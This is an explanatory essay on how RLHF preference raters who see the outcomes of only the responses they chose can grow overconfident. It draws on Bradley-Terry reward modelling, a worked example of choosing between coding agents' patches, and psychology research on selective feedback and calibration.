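# Can people who rate AI responses learn from the consequences of only the responses they chose?

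## What does a preference rater decide, and what does the rater find out afterwards?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its output. A rater reads two responses to the same request and says which is better. The preferred response is called the chosen response, and the other is the rejected response. Developers collect thousands of these comparisons and use them to shift the system towards the kind of response raters preferred. Some raters are paid contractors and some are ordinary users of a product. Developers also use AI models in the same role.

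Developers use preferences mainly for questions that have no answer key. Lambert's *Lecture 8*, from a course on RLHF, gives the examples of which poem is better and which explanation is clearer. Where a program can check the answer, as with a maths problem or a software test, developers can train on the check instead. So a rater often works on questions that nobody can mark at the time. If the rater ever learns that a preference was mistaken, it will usually be later, from what happened when somebody used the response.

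### From a comparison to a trained system

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the method that became standard. The team hired 40 contractors to write examples of good answers, then trained the language model GPT-3 to imitate them. Next, the contractors ranked several of the model's responses to the same prompt. The team used rankings for about 33,000 prompts to train a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score. The language model then produced new responses, the reward model scored them, and training made high-scoring kinds of response more likely. The main measure of success was again what raters preferred, and contractors preferred the outputs of a small model trained this way to those of a GPT-3 more than 100 times its size.

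To get from rankings to scores, developers need a rule that connects the two. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, which *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still treats as the common choice. If the reward model gives response A the score r_A and response B the score r_B, then

$$P(\text{rater prefers A to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

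The predicted chance that a rater prefers A depends only on how far A's score is above B's. Equal scores mean a 50% chance, a lead of one point means 73%, and a lead of three points means 95%. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings gives the odds that one beats the other. Training adjusts the reward model so that its predictions fit the recorded choices. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's choice. A probability of 73% gives a penalty of about 0.31, while 27% gives about 1.31 and moves the scores further.

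Lambert's online textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, points out that adding ten points to every score changes nothing, because the formula uses only the differences between scores. Comparisons therefore show how responses rank against each other, but not whether any of them is good. The book's chapter on preference data adds that the chosen answer is often just better than the alternatives on the screen, without being correct. Even when both answers are wrong, the pair is still useful for training.

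The formula also has no term for consequences. It describes what raters pick, and whether the pick turned out well plays no part. Christiano and colleagues did make an allowance for human error, by assuming a 10% chance that the rater answers at random. Random slips of that sort tend to cancel out over many comparisons. A mistake that raters make consistently does not cancel out, and a reward model that fits their choices well will reproduce it. (Some developers skip the reward model and train the system directly on the pairs, a method called direct preference optimisation, which *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) describes alongside the standard recipe. Consistent mistakes pass through that route too.)

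### What comes back to the rater

A programmer might ask two AI agents to fix the same bug. Each agent writes a patch, a set of changes to the code. She reads both, merges the one she prefers into the program and deletes the other. Over the next few weeks she sees whether the bug stays fixed and whether anything else breaks, but she never sees what the deleted patch would have done.

People do work this way. The makers of Emdash, a tool that runs several coding agents side by side, advise users to merge the best solution and discard the rest. By 2026 the coding tool Cursor had a command that gave one task to several models at once, each in its own copy of the code, so that the user could choose the best result. OpenAI added a similar feature to its coding agent Codex, according to an announcement that a user reposted under the title *Codex generates multiple responses simultaneously*. Lambert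 notes that some applications use such choices to train models and others only to compare them. The programmer is a rater in either case, and she learns the same things about her own judgment.

Outcome feedback is information about what happened after someone used a response, not comments on the response itself. A rater may get outcome feedback for neither response, only the chosen one, or both.

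Paid raters normally don't learn what followed from their choices. In the procedure that Ouyang and colleagues describe, the rankings are used to train the reward model, and no step sends a result back to the contractor. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) bases a criticism of RLHF on this lack of feedback. How much a response helps often depends on what the user later does with it, so the rater has to predict that, and the response can influence the prediction. A shopper who reads cheerful advice about a television may rate the advice highly and regret the purchase a week later.

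The programmer, by contrast, gets chosen-only feedback, which means she sees the result of the patch she merged but not of the one she deleted. Psychologists call this selective, partial or conditional feedback. Raters who compare responses at every turn of a chat get it too, because, as Lambert explains, the chat usually continues from the chosen answer. They see where that answer leads, but not where the other would have led. Liang and colleagues created a similar situation in an experiment, though it didn't involve choosing between two responses. Their 200 online participants questioned a shopping chatbot and then decided whether to buy. Buyers afterwards learned whether the product met their requirement, while those who bought nothing learned nothing more.

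In the early days of RLHF, raters were more likely than they are now to get full feedback, meaning the result of both responses. The raters who worked for Christiano and colleagues compared pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game, and typically answered within three to five seconds. Both behaviours had already taken place, so a rater judging attempts at a backflip could see how the robot moved in each, whereas someone who reads two code patches has seen neither of them run. The raters still didn't see what the robot did after each clip ended.

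The programmer can close some of this gap by running the project's tests on both patches before she deletes either one, since her tools keep them in separate copies of the code. This gives her full feedback on whatever the tests cover. If both patches pass, any difference between them will show only in use.

### Confidence, calibration and the illusion of validity

A reasonable measure of how well the programmer chooses is her preference accuracy, which is how often she picks the patch that works when one would work and the other would fail. Pairs in which both would work or both would fail are excluded because they have no right answer on this measure.

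Calibration is the agreement between how sure people are and how often they are right. Suppose the programmer judges 100 pairs of the kind that count, and each time says she is 80% sure of her pick. She is well calibrated if she is right on 80 of them, and overconfident by 20 percentage points if she is right on 60. Good calibration does not require skill. A colleague who picks by tossing a coin and says he is 50% sure is perfectly calibrated but useless as a rater. Nobody can work out the programmer's accuracy or calibration without knowing what the deleted patches would have done.

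Kahneman and Tversky (1973), in *On the Psychology of Prediction*, give an example of what overconfidence looks like in numbers. Their subjects read short sketches of five ninth-grade boys and guessed which of nine fields of graduate study each had later entered. The experimenters told one group that students like them get about 55% of such guesses right, and told another group about 27%. Asked for the probability that their first guess was correct, the groups gave averages of 70% and 56%. The gloomier figure did lower people's confidence, but it left them about twice as sure as the figure warranted. (The yardstick here is the accuracy the subjects had heard about, not a score of their actual guesses.)

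In the same article, Kahneman and Tversky published the first definition of the "illusion of validity", the fact that "people are prone to experience much confidence in highly fallible judgments". They argue that confidence depends on how consistent the evidence is, which can be a poor guide to how well it predicts. In one experiment, subjects predicted students' grades from pairs of aptitude tests. The experimenters told them that all the tests predicted grades equally well, but that the tests were highly correlated in one pair and uncorrelated in the other. The uncorrelated pair allows better predictions because correlated tests largely repeat each other, yet subjects were more confident with the correlated pair. A patch whose code, comments and explanation all agree might well inspire confidence for the same reason, though that is an extrapolation from grades to software.

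Kahneman coined the phrase before the article appeared, when he was a young psychologist in the Israeli army helping to assess candidates for officer training. The Davidson Institute quotes his recollection that it took almost twenty years to reach the technical literature. *Don't Blink! The Hazards of Confidence* (Kahneman, 2011) describes one of the tests. Eight candidates who didn't know each other had to get themselves and a long log over a six-foot wall without letting the log touch the wall or the ground. The assessors watched who took charge and who gave up, and felt sure that they had seen each man's character. Every few months they compared their assessments with the opinions of commanders at the officer school, and each time they found that they had done little better than guess. They still felt just as sure about the next batch of candidates.

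This is partly a case of chosen-only feedback, since the assessors ruled out the candidates who looked weakest and the school reported only on those who got in. But the assessors had also graded the successful candidates, and comparing those grades with the men's later performance showed that the grades were nearly worthless. The assessors knew this but did not feel less certain. In the 1973 experiments, subjects received no outcome feedback at all. The illusion of validity, meaning unwarranted confidence, can therefore arise with or without such feedback. That seeing only the results of one's own choices helps sustain the illusion is a further claim, which the psychologists Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth later turned into a model.

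### Three beliefs that good results can blur

Say that the programmer has by now merged 40 patches, and 36 of them worked. She might come away believing any of these:

1. "The patches I chose were good."
2. "They were better than the ones I deleted."
3. "I am good at telling which of two patches is better."

The record is direct evidence that the patches she chose were good. Showing that they were better than the deleted ones would require the difference in quality within each pair, which is what the Bradley-Terry scores express, but the record lacks the deleted patches' results. When a merged patch works, she sees the same result whether the deleted one would have worked or crashed the program. Her preference accuracy, meaning how well she tells better patches from worse ones, also depends on those missing results across many pairs. If the agents write working patches nine times in ten,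 she could have chosen by coin toss and expected 36 successes.

She may take the 36 successes as support for all three beliefs and become more confident in her judgment of patches without getting better at judging them. If the tool's maker trains a reward model on her choices, that model will reproduce her consistent mistakes, and her good record gives her no reason to look for them.

She doesn't have to make this mistake. She might conclude that the agents are good and give herself no credit. When a merged patch fails, she can also read the code to find out why, and the reason may help her judge the next pair. Psychologists have measured versions of the tendency to go from "this worked" to "I can tell what works" in other tasks, but apparently not yet in people who rate AI responses. The proposed remedies are to show raters simulated consequences or to follow up a random sample of rejected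 responses. Both are meant to give the rater more information than what happened to the one patch she merged.

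## What can the results of chosen responses show about a preference?

How much the programmer learns from the patches she merges depends partly on her psychology, but there is also a limit that doesn't. Suppose she has no vanity and a perfect memory, and draws exactly the conclusions her record supports. She wants to use the results of the patches she merged to work out her preference accuracy, which is how often she chose the working patch in pairs where only one would work.

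### One hundred pairs

Suppose she judges 100 pairs of patches. In 70 pairs both patches would work, in 20 exactly one would, and in 10 neither would. Her judgment matters only in the 20 "decisive" pairs where exactly one would work, because in the other 80 she gets the same result whichever patch she merges.

| Rater | Successes where both patches work | Successes in decisive pairs | Successes she sees | Successes among deleted patches (unseen) |
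|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right in decisive pairs | 70 | 20 | 90 | 70 |
| Guesses | 70 | 10 | 80 | 80 |
| Always wrong in decisive pairs | 70 | 0 | 70 | 90 |

(The guesser's figures are averages, so actual results will vary a little by chance.) Even a rater who gets every decisive pair wrong sees 70 of 100 merged patches succeed. Perfect judgment would raise that to only 90, and any record in that range looks respectable.

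If *a* is her preference accuracy, the share of merged patches that succeed is 0.70 + 0.20*a*. For any set of pairs, let *b* be the share in which both responses would succeed, *d* the share that are decisive, and *s* the success rate she observes. Then

$$s = b + d\,a \qquad\text{and so}\qquad a = \frac{s - b}{d}$$

She can measure *s* by counting. But *b* and *d* describe pairs, and she only ever sees the result of one half of each pair. An observed success rate of 80% fits all of these situations:

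| Both work | One works | Both fail | Preference accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20 | 20 | 100% |
| 70 | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| 80 | 20 | 0 | 0% |
| 80 | 0 | 20 | No decisive pairs, so nothing to measure |

Collecting more results won't help her choose between the rows, because every row predicts the same 80% success rate. More results only make her estimate of that rate more precise. Its standard error (the typical size of the error due to luck) is about 4 percentage points after 100 pairs and 0.4 points after 10,000. Statisticians say that a quantity like *a* is "not identified" by the data, meaning that different values of it would produce exactly the same observations.

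She can learn more by assuming how often both, one or neither of the patches in a pair work, but her conclusion then depends heavily on that assumption. Suppose both work in 70% of pairs, one works in 20% and neither works in 10%. A perfect rater would succeed 90% of the time and a guesser 80%, so a perfect rater is about 4.3 times as likely as a guesser to produce her earlier record of 36 working patches out of 40. Now suppose the agents' patches work 90% of the time on average instead of 80%, with both working in 85% of pairs, one in 10% and neither in 5%. A perfect rater would succeed 95% of the time and a guesser 90%, so a guesser is about 2.3 times as likely as a perfect rater to produce the same record.

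### A limit on regret

The record of merged patches limits how many of her choices could have been regrettable. A choice is regrettable if the merged patch failed and the deleted one would have worked. Every regrettable choice is therefore among the failures she observed, so if 80 of 100 merged patches worked, at most 20 choices were regrettable. In general, the share of regrettable choices, *d*(1 − *a*), can't exceed the failure rate, 1 − *s*.

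The number of regrettable failures is often lower than the total number of failures, because some were unavoidable. In the 100-pair example, the guesser sees 20 failures. Ten are regrettable, and the other 10 come from pairs in which both patches would have failed. The rater who is always wrong sees 30 failures, 20 of them regrettable, and the perfect rater sees 10, none of them regrettable. None of the three can tell from her own results which failures were avoidable.

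For the programmer with 36 successes out of 40, the limit is four regrettable choices. That may be all she needs to know. If she only wants working software, perfect judgment could have gained her at most four more working patches. (This is a fact about the 40 patches she has already merged. With so few, luck could be hiding a long-run failure rate of a little over 20%, so she should allow for more regrettable choices in future.)

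The limit is less reassuring to a developer who wants to train a reward model on her choices. A success rate of 98% is compatible with a preference accuracy of zero if only two pairs in 100 were decisive and she got both wrong. The limit also doesn't carry over to harder work. If she moves on to bugs where both patches work in 30 pairs out of 100 and exactly one works in 50, and she is still wrong in every decisive pair, she will see 30 successes, where a guesser would see about 55. Her judgment was just as bad on the easy bugs, but it did little harm there because so few pairs were decisive.

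It is also a limit only on the number of bad choices, not on how much harm they did. One of the four failed patches might have deleted customers' data that the patch she passed over would have left alone.

### Einhorn and Hogarth's model

*Confidence in Judgment* (1978), an article by Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth, deals with a similar problem in the judgments people make to choose between actions. Einhorn and Hogarth wanted to explain why the illusion of validity lasts, given that experts and nonexperts alike had done poorly in research on clinical judgment and probability estimates. They argue that experience can build and sustain people's confidence in their judgment instead of reducing it.

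Einhorn and Hogarth (1981), in *Behavioral Decision Theory*, a review of research on judgment and choice, restate the argument and use job applicants as an example. An employer might give each applicant an overall rating, hire those above some cutoff and later look at how the hires perform. She can't see how the rejected applicants would have performed. What she sees is a hit rate, the share of hires who do well, and it depends on three things:

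- the base rate, which is the share of all applicants who would do well if she hired them;
- the selection ratio, which is the share she hires;
- the validity of her ratings, which is how strongly they correlate with later performance, from 0 for worthless ratings to 1 for perfect ones.

Personnel psychologists had been using this relationship for decades. H. C. Taylor and J. T. Russell published tables of it in 1939, and O'Reilly's *The Taylor-Russell Tables* reproduces some of the figures. With a base rate of 5%, ratings with no validity produce a hit rate of 5%, whatever share of applicants the employer hires. Ratings with a validity of 0.15 raise the hit rate to 9% if the employer hires only the top 5% of applicants, and to 7% if she hires the top 30%. Hiring a smaller share of applicants therefore raises the hit rate only if the ratings have some validity.

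*Taylor-Russell and the Thomas-Owen-Gunst multivariate extension*, a guide to software for these calculations, has an example with a much higher base rate. Scaled up to 1,000 applicants, its figures describe an employer who hires 200 people from a pool in which 500 would do well. About 139 of the hires do well, a hit rate of 70%, which ratings with a validity of about 0.35 would produce. She never learns that about 361 of the 800 people she turned away would also have done well.

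Another employer might have worthless ratings but a better pool, in which 70% of applicants would do well. Her hit rate would also be 70%, so the two employers would see the same results from their hires, though only the first has any skill in choosing them. The software can calculate the validity needed to produce a given hit rate, but the user has to supply the base rate and the selection ratio. An employer knows the selection ratio, which is the share of applicants she hired, but she doesn't know the base rate, because it includes the people she rejected.

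In the 1978 article's model, a person's confidence depends on how much experience she has had and on how frequent and how important her positive and negative results were. Einhorn and Hogarth generated results from different combinations of validity and features of the task, and report that under a wide range of conditions people could learn to be overconfident in poor judgment and remain so. This finding depends on an assumption about how people respond to success, which experiments have to test. The arithmetic of hit rates holds however people respond to success.

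The review gives some reasons to think that real people would do worse than she does. In experiments with simulated opinion polls, the psychologist W. K. Estes found that people stored results as counts instead of probabilities. To turn a count into a probability, they also have to pay attention to the times the event did not happen, which puts an extra burden on memory. "Thirty-six of my patches worked" is easier to remember than "36 out of 40", and there is no matching figure for the deleted patches. People also seldom look for evidence that would prove them wrong. The review mentions that few people test their political or religious beliefs by reading newspapers and books that oppose them.

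In *Learning from experience and suboptimal rules in decision making*, Einhorn called tasks of this kind "outcome-irrelevant learning structures". According to the 1981 review, good results in such a task can be useless for correcting poor judgment, or even harmful, when the person doesn't understand how the task produces them. The review's example is a shopper who buys a product only if it passes all of several tests. Being pleased with her purchases might strengthen her attachment to the rule, to the particular products or to both. But her satisfaction is no evidence about the products she rejected, some of which might have pleased her more.

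### Two responses instead of one applicant

The programmer has an advantage over the employer because she gets one result from every pair. A mistaken choice always appears in her record as a failure, and the limit on regret follows from this. The employer has no comparable limit because she gets no result from the people she rejects. Her record would look the same whether all or none of the 800 people she turned away had been excellent.

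Rejecting something good also harms the programmer less than the employer. An employer who still has posts to fill loses out with each good applicant they turn away. When both patches would work, the programmer has to delete one and loses nothing by it. In the 100-pair example, the perfect rater deletes 70 working patches without making a mistake.

But the programmer learns less from a failure than the employer does. An employer whose hire does badly knows that she should have rejected that person, whereas a programmer whose merged patch fails knows that the one she deleted might have failed too. Half of the failures in the guesser's record come from pairs in which she could not have done better, so she can't reliably learn how to choose even from her failures.

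The selection ratio also drops out. A rater who must choose one of two responses always accepts exactly half of them, so she can't improve her hit rate by being stricter, as an employer with some skill can. (If the tool lets her reject both patches, she regains that option, along with the employer's problem of cases that yield no result.)

The base rate also no longer contains enough information about the task. In the 100-pair example, 160 of the 200 patches would work, a base rate of 80%. If the outcomes of the two patches in a pair were independent, the same base rate would give 64 pairs in which both work, 32 decisive pairs and 4 in which both fail. A perfect rater would then see 96 successes instead of 90. The example has fewer decisive pairs because some of its bugs are easy for both agents and some are hard for both. The more often the agents succeed or fail together, the less a rater's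 skill can affect her results, and if they always did, there would be no decisive pairs and her skill would make no difference. Pairs from a single model may come closer to this extreme than pairs from two very different models, though how close depends on the particular models.

### When chosen results are informative

If the programmer knows the base rate for her kind of bug, she can tell whether she chooses better than chance. A guesser's success rate equals the base rate, so anything above it is evidence of skill. Suppose that 80% of the agents' patches work and 85% of her merged patches work. Her preference accuracy must then be above 50%, but it could be anywhere from 62.5% to 100%. It is 62.5% if no pair contains two failing patches. In 100 pairs, the 40 failing patches would then make 40 pairs decisive, and she would reach 85 successes by getting 25 of those 40 right. It is 100% if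 only 10 pairs are decisive and she gets all of them right.

She would need a lot of patches for this. A lead of five points over the base rate could easily be luck with 100 pairs, but that would be unlikely with 1,000. The base rate must also come from the same sort of work, because an agent that fixes 80% of the bugs in a public test may fix a much smaller share of the bugs in her program.

If she also knew how many pairs were decisive, she could use the formula to estimate her accuracy, but only roughly. In the 100-pair example, the estimate would have a standard error of 20 percentage points if she were guessing. She would need 1,600 pairs to reduce that to 5 points, or 500 if she saw both results in every pair.

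An outside standard, a way to judge one response regardless of how the other turned out, can also help.

Suppose a merged patch fails because it crashes on empty files. The programmer then has a test she can apply to any patch, including the rejected one if she kept a copy. Or suppose she knows at least one patch in every pair works, because the tool's maker removed pairs in which both fail. Every failure is then a mistaken choice, and 20 failures in 100 pairs mean exactly 20 mistakes. Decision theorists instead recommend judging a decision by how the person made it, since results depend partly on luck. Einhorn and Hogarth see merit in this but point out that the process is complicated to assess, while results are visible and often clear.

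She can also learn something if she merges a certain kind of patch in some pairs and deletes it in others. Suppose each pair contains a small fix and a larger rewrite. She has merged 60 rewrites, of which 48 worked (80%), and 40 small fixes, of which 38 worked (95%). She can use the small fixes she merged to estimate how the ones she deleted would have done, and the comparison suggests she should pick small fixes more often. If she had always merged the rewrite, she would have no results for small fixes.

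The comparison is weak because it treats the small fixes she merged as representative of all small fixes. Hogarth and colleagues (2015), in *Kind and Wicked Learning Environments*, note that people usually justify generalising from a sample on the grounds that it is a random draw from the population in question. Her merged fixes are not a random draw. She may have picked small fixes only when the bug was simple, in which case the 95% reflects the bugs more than the fixes. The comparison is sound only if her reasons for picking a small fix had nothing to do with its chance of working, or if she can allow for those reasons, for instance by comparing patches for equally simple bugs.

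Disagreement between raters can supply some of the missing results. Suppose a rater and a colleague judge the same pairs of patches, and each tries out the patch they prefer in a separate copy of the program. When they disagree, together they see the results of both patches, which is full feedback. But they learn nothing about a patch they both rejected. If confident explanations mislead both of them into choosing the same worse patch, their results will not expose the mistake.

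Two raters can learn something by comparing their success rates, even if they work on different pairs, as long as the pairs are assigned at random. The unknown *b* cancels out, so the difference between their success rates is *d* multiplied by the difference between their accuracies. Given enough pairs, the rater with the higher success rate is probably the better judge, but she may still be a bad one. In the 100-pair example, raters with accuracies of 10% and 40% would see 72 and 78 successes, though both would be less accurate than a coin toss.

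### Results that the rater helped to produce

The calculations so far assume that merging a patch doesn't change its chance of working. In practice the programmer will probably correct small faults in the patch she merged and adjust the code around it. If a guesser fixes half of her 20 failing patches, she sees 90 successes, as many as a perfect rater who fixes none. Her record then reflects her skill at repairing patches as well as choosing them.

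Einhorn and Hogarth illustrate this with a waiter in a busy restaurant who believes he can tell which customers will tip well. He gives those customers better service, which brings in better tips and so confirms his prediction. To find out whether he can tell, he could give poor service to some of the customers he expects to tip well and good service to some he expects to tip badly. If he is a good judge of customers, the experiment will cost him money. The programmer could do much the same by occasionally merging the patch she likes less and maintaining it just as carefully, at the risk of putting worse code into her program. Einhorn and Hogarth doubt that people would always accept such a loss, even if they understood why they needed the experiment.

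## Do people who see only the results of their choices become overconfident?

Einhorn and Hogarth assumed in their model that people grow surer of their judgment as good results accumulate. Psychologists have since run related experiments in which people see the results of only the options they choose, often comparing them with people who see the results of every option. Participants chose among companies, paintings, cards or abstract symbols, and none rated AI responses. People who see only the results of their choices might choose worse, believe false things about the options they rejected, or be surer of their choices than their accuracy warrants, but the evidence for these worries is uneven.

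### Selecting too few companies

*Constructivist Coding* (Elwin, Juslin and colleagues, 2007) tested the common concern that people learn badly from selective feedback. *Effect of Conditional Feedback on Learning* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) describes the experiment and then simulates it. Sixty-four people tried to pick out profitable companies using four numbers about each, such as staff size. Half of the companies were profitable. One group of 32 practised on 120 companies and learned how each one had done. The other 32 practised on 240 companies but learned only about those they selected. Everyone then judged 60 more companies without feedback.

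In this final test, people who had practised with full feedback selected 52% of the companies, close to the true share of profitable ones, while those who had practised with selective feedback selected only 33%. The latter group had become too strict, but Elwin and colleagues found that they performed no worse.

The extra practice may be part of the explanation. Someone who selects half of 240 companies sees 120 results, as many as a person with full feedback sees in 120 trials. The experiment therefore doesn't show that losing half of the results does no harm.

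Strictness also costs surprisingly little accuracy, as Ghaffarzadegan's model makes clear. In the model, each company makes an impression on the judge, which is a number. Impressions of unprofitable companies follow a bell curve centred on 0, and impressions of profitable ones follow a bell curve centred on 1. Both curves have a standard deviation of 1, so they overlap a good deal. The judge selects every company whose impression exceeds a threshold. When half of the companies are profitable, the best threshold is 0.5, midway between the two averages. A threshold of 1 produces a selection rate of 33%, the same as in the experiment. For every 100 companies, the model's assumptions imply these averages:

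| Threshold | Companies selected | Correct decisions | Unprofitable companies selected | Profitable companies rejected | Share of selected companies that make a profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | 69 | 15 | 15 | 69% |
| 1.0 | 33 | 67 | 8 | 25 | 76% |

The stricter judge makes only two more mistakes in 100 decisions, a difference that an experiment with 32 people in each group could easily miss. But 76% of the companies she selects make a profit, instead of 69%, so she has good reason to feel that her judgment has improved even though it has become slightly worse.

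### Why the threshold rises

Elwin and colleagues concluded that people reconstruct their experience from what they know about the task, filling in a missing result with the one they expected. The researchers called this "constructivist coding". For example, a person who rejects a company because it looks unprofitable will later treat it as one more unprofitable company.

Ghaffarzadegan simulated the effect of this habit on a judge's threshold. Whenever the simulated judge believes she has made a mistake, she moves her threshold a small part of the way towards the impression the company made on her. Suppose her threshold is 0.5. If she selects a company with an impression of 0.9 and it loses money, she raises the threshold a little. If she rejects one with an impression of 0.2 and learns that it made a profit, she lowers it a little. With full feedback she makes both kinds of correction,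 and they balance when the threshold is about right. A simulated judge who began with a threshold of −2, and so selected almost everything, ended up close to 0.5.

With selective feedback, she never learns whether a company she rejected made a profit. If she also assumes that all her rejections were right, she has no reason to lower the threshold. She raises it each time she selects a bad company, until she hardly ever selects one. Her assumption is wrong, because even at the best threshold, about 31% of the companies she rejects would have made a profit.

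This account fits the experiment well. Elwin and colleagues' model predicted a selection rate of 34%, and the actual rate was 33%. But Ghaffarzadegan found that many other combinations of skill, speed of adjustment and belief about rejected companies would produce nearly the same rate. The participants could have selected at this rate without believing that every rejection was right, but in all the combinations that fitted, they underestimated how many good companies they had rejected.

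If people assume that their rejections were right, the harm should depend on how common good cases are. Stewart, Mumpower and Holzworth (2012) set this base rate at 20%, 50% or 80% in *Learning to Make Selection and Detection Decisions*. People with full feedback performed best, as the researchers had expected, but the difference was small after 300 practice trials. At base rates of 50% and 80%, people who got feedback only after saying yes said yes less often than people with full feedback. At 20%, they eventually said yes about as often, but took longer to reach that point.

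The bell curves in Ghaffarzadegan's model suggest a reason. With the best threshold for each base rate, about 17% of rejected cases would be good when the base rate is 20%, 31% when it is 50% and 39% when it is 80%. Believing that every rejected case was bad is therefore closest to the truth when good cases are rare.

Stewart and colleagues suggest, based on their simulations, that the low rate of positive decisions may reflect overconfidence about cases without feedback. They infer this from how often people said yes, which is weaker evidence than asking them directly how sure they were.

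The programmer can't become too strict in this way if she has to merge one patch from every pair. But she can still assume results for the patches she deleted, and those assumptions will affect how good she thinks she is at choosing.

### Rejected paintings and rejected cards

Biderman and Shohamy (2021), in *Memory and decision making interact to shape the value of unchosen options*, studied choices between two options, which are closer to the programmer's task. In their largest experiment, 235 participants played art dealers. They chose one painting from each pair and wrote down their reasons. Later they learned which of their chosen paintings had made a profit at auction, but learned nothing about the ones they had rejected.

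The experimenters then offered participants pairs of rejected paintings, with a bonus for picking the more valuable one. In each pair, one painting had been rejected in favor of a painting that made a profit, and the other in favor of one that didn't. Participants had no evidence about either, so they should have picked each kind about half the time. They picked the one rejected in favor of a profitable painting only 43% of the time.

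When the experimenters asked directly, participants also judged a rejected painting less likely to have made a profit if the chosen one had. They estimated that the rejected painting would have made a profit in 39% of those cases, and in 54% of cases where the chosen one hadn't. Biderman and Shohamy found the same bias in people's choices across five experiments with 612 participants.

The instructions did not suggest that one painting in each pair had to succeed and the other fail. Only 22 of the 235 participants said afterwards that they had assumed this, and excluding them raised the figure from 43% to 45%.

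Biderman and Shohamy think that weighing two options against each other links them in memory, so that learning something good about one makes people think worse of the other. People who remembered the original pairs better showed a stronger bias. However, when the experimenters showed some pairs six times and others twice, participants had better memory for the pairs they saw more often but were no more biased about them. Better memory may therefore be correlated with the bias without causing it.

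The art dealers made all their choices before they learned any results. In *Computational mechanisms underlying latent value updating of unchosen actions*, Ben-Artzi, Kessler and colleagues (2023) found a similar bias in people who saw the result of each choice immediately. Their 178 online participants repeatedly chose between two cards, which a computer drew at random from a set of four. Each card's chance of winning drifted over time, independently of the others. Sometimes a card that a participant had just rejected came up again on the next trial, beside a card that had not been offered on the previous one. Participants picked the rejected card 43% of the time if the card they had chosen over it had won, and 49% of the time if that card had not won.

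The effect was about as large in another 49 people, at 45% and 51%. Their instructions stressed that each result applied only to the chosen card, and a quiz checked that they understood this. So a plain warning doesn't seem to remove the bias.

Ben-Artzi and colleagues found no sign that the effect was stronger for slower or harder decisions, though one might expect it to be if deliberation created the link. Their data fitted a simpler explanation better. People seem to keep two running scores for each card, one for how things go when they choose it and another for when they reject it. A programmer who works like this would remember that things turned out fine the last time she deleted this agent's patch, even though the good result came from the patch she merged instead.

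This explanation works even if the card players had no beliefs about what the rejected card would have paid, but the art dealers did have such beliefs, since they stated them when asked.

### From a filled-in result to a belief about skill

If exactly one option in each pair can succeed, it is reasonable to assume that the rejected option would have done the opposite of the chosen one. This is true of two AI answers that contradict each other on a yes-or-no question, but usually not of two patches. For the guesser in the earlier example of 100 pairs, the deleted patch would have worked in 88% of the pairs where the merged one worked (70 of 80), but in only 50% of those where it failed (10 of 20). A working patch is a sign that the bug was easy, which makes the deleted patch more likely to have worked too, whereas the art dealers' bias runs in the other direction.

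What the programmer assumes about deleted patches determines how she reads her own record of 36 successes and 4 failures. These are some of the assumptions she might make, with only decisive pairs counted as right or wrong:

| Her assumption about deleted patches | Pairs she thinks she got right | Pairs she thinks she got wrong | Preference accuracy she credits herself with |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them would have failed | 36 | 0 | 100% |
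| Each would have done the opposite of the merged patch | 36 | 4 | 90% |
| Half would have worked, whatever the merged patch did | 18 | 2 | 90% |
| 90% would have worked, whatever the merged patch did | 3.6 | 3.6 | 50% |

The top row applies constructivist coding to pairs, in an extreme form. She expected the deleted patch to be worse, so she assumes it would have failed. She therefore credits her 36 successes to good choices and blames her four failures on bad luck, since she thinks the other patch would have failed too. If she instead assumes the deleted patch would have had the opposite result, she counts her failures against herself but still mistakes her success rate for her accuracy. If the agents' patches work 90% of the time and her choices are no better than chance, the bottom row is about right.

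This is a calculation, and nobody in the experiments with paintings and cards estimated their own accuracy across pairs. But it shows that a person can come to think very highly of her own judgment just by underrating the options she rejected, even if she isn't vain and her memory is good.

### How sure are people?

Lebreton, Bacily and colleagues (2019) measured confidence directly in *Contextual influence on confidence judgments in human reinforcement learning*. In their second experiment, 18 participants repeatedly chose between two abstract symbols. In some pairs, each symbol paid either €1 or 10 cents, with the better one paying €1 three times in four and the worse one paying it one time in four. In other pairs, each symbol cost either €1 or 10 cents, and participants had to learn which cost less on average. They saw only the chosen symbol's result for half of the pairs and both symbols'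 results for the other half.

After each choice, and before seeing any result, participants rated from 50% to 100% how sure they were that they had picked the better symbol. This question is close to one about preference accuracy because it concerns which option is better, not whether the next result will be good.

Participants also had a reason to report their confidence honestly. On one random trial in each session, a computer drew a number between 50 and 100. If a participant's stated confidence was at least that high, she won €5 if her choice had been right. If her confidence was lower, she got a lottery ticket with that percent chance of winning €5. A person who is 70% sure does best by saying 70%, since she then gets the ticket whenever it gives her a better chance of winning than her own choice does.

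Participants were overconfident by 14.0 percentage points with chosen-only feedback on gains. They were overconfident by 2.5 points with full feedback on gains and by 1.6 points with chosen-only feedback on losses.

It would be natural to conclude that seeing only good news about their own choices had made people surer of themselves. To check this, one has to separate confidence from accuracy. A later article, Ting, Palminteri and colleagues (2020), in *Robust valence-induced biases on motor response and confidence in human reinforcement learning*, gives regression results for the same participants, from which their average confidence in each condition can be worked out. Subtracting overconfidence from confidence then gives accuracy:

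| Condition | Confidence | Accuracy | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains, chosen-only feedback | 84.6% | 70.6% | 14.0 |
| Gains, full feedback | 85.9% | 83.4% | 2.5 |
| Losses, chosen-only feedback | 74.9% | 73.3% | 1.6 |
| Losses, full feedback | 79.0% | 80.8% | −1.8 |

(The −1.8 follows from the average over all four conditions, which was 4.1. The four accuracy figures average 77%, as they should.)

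In choices involving gains, people were about 13 points less accurate when they saw only the result of the option they chose than when they saw both results, but only about one point less confident. Their greater overconfidence therefore came entirely from lower accuracy.

With chosen-only feedback, overconfidence was 12.4 points higher on gains than on losses. Higher confidence accounts for about 9.7 points of this difference and lower accuracy for 2.7. Participants had the same information in both conditions and learned about equally well, but they were much more confident in the gains condition.

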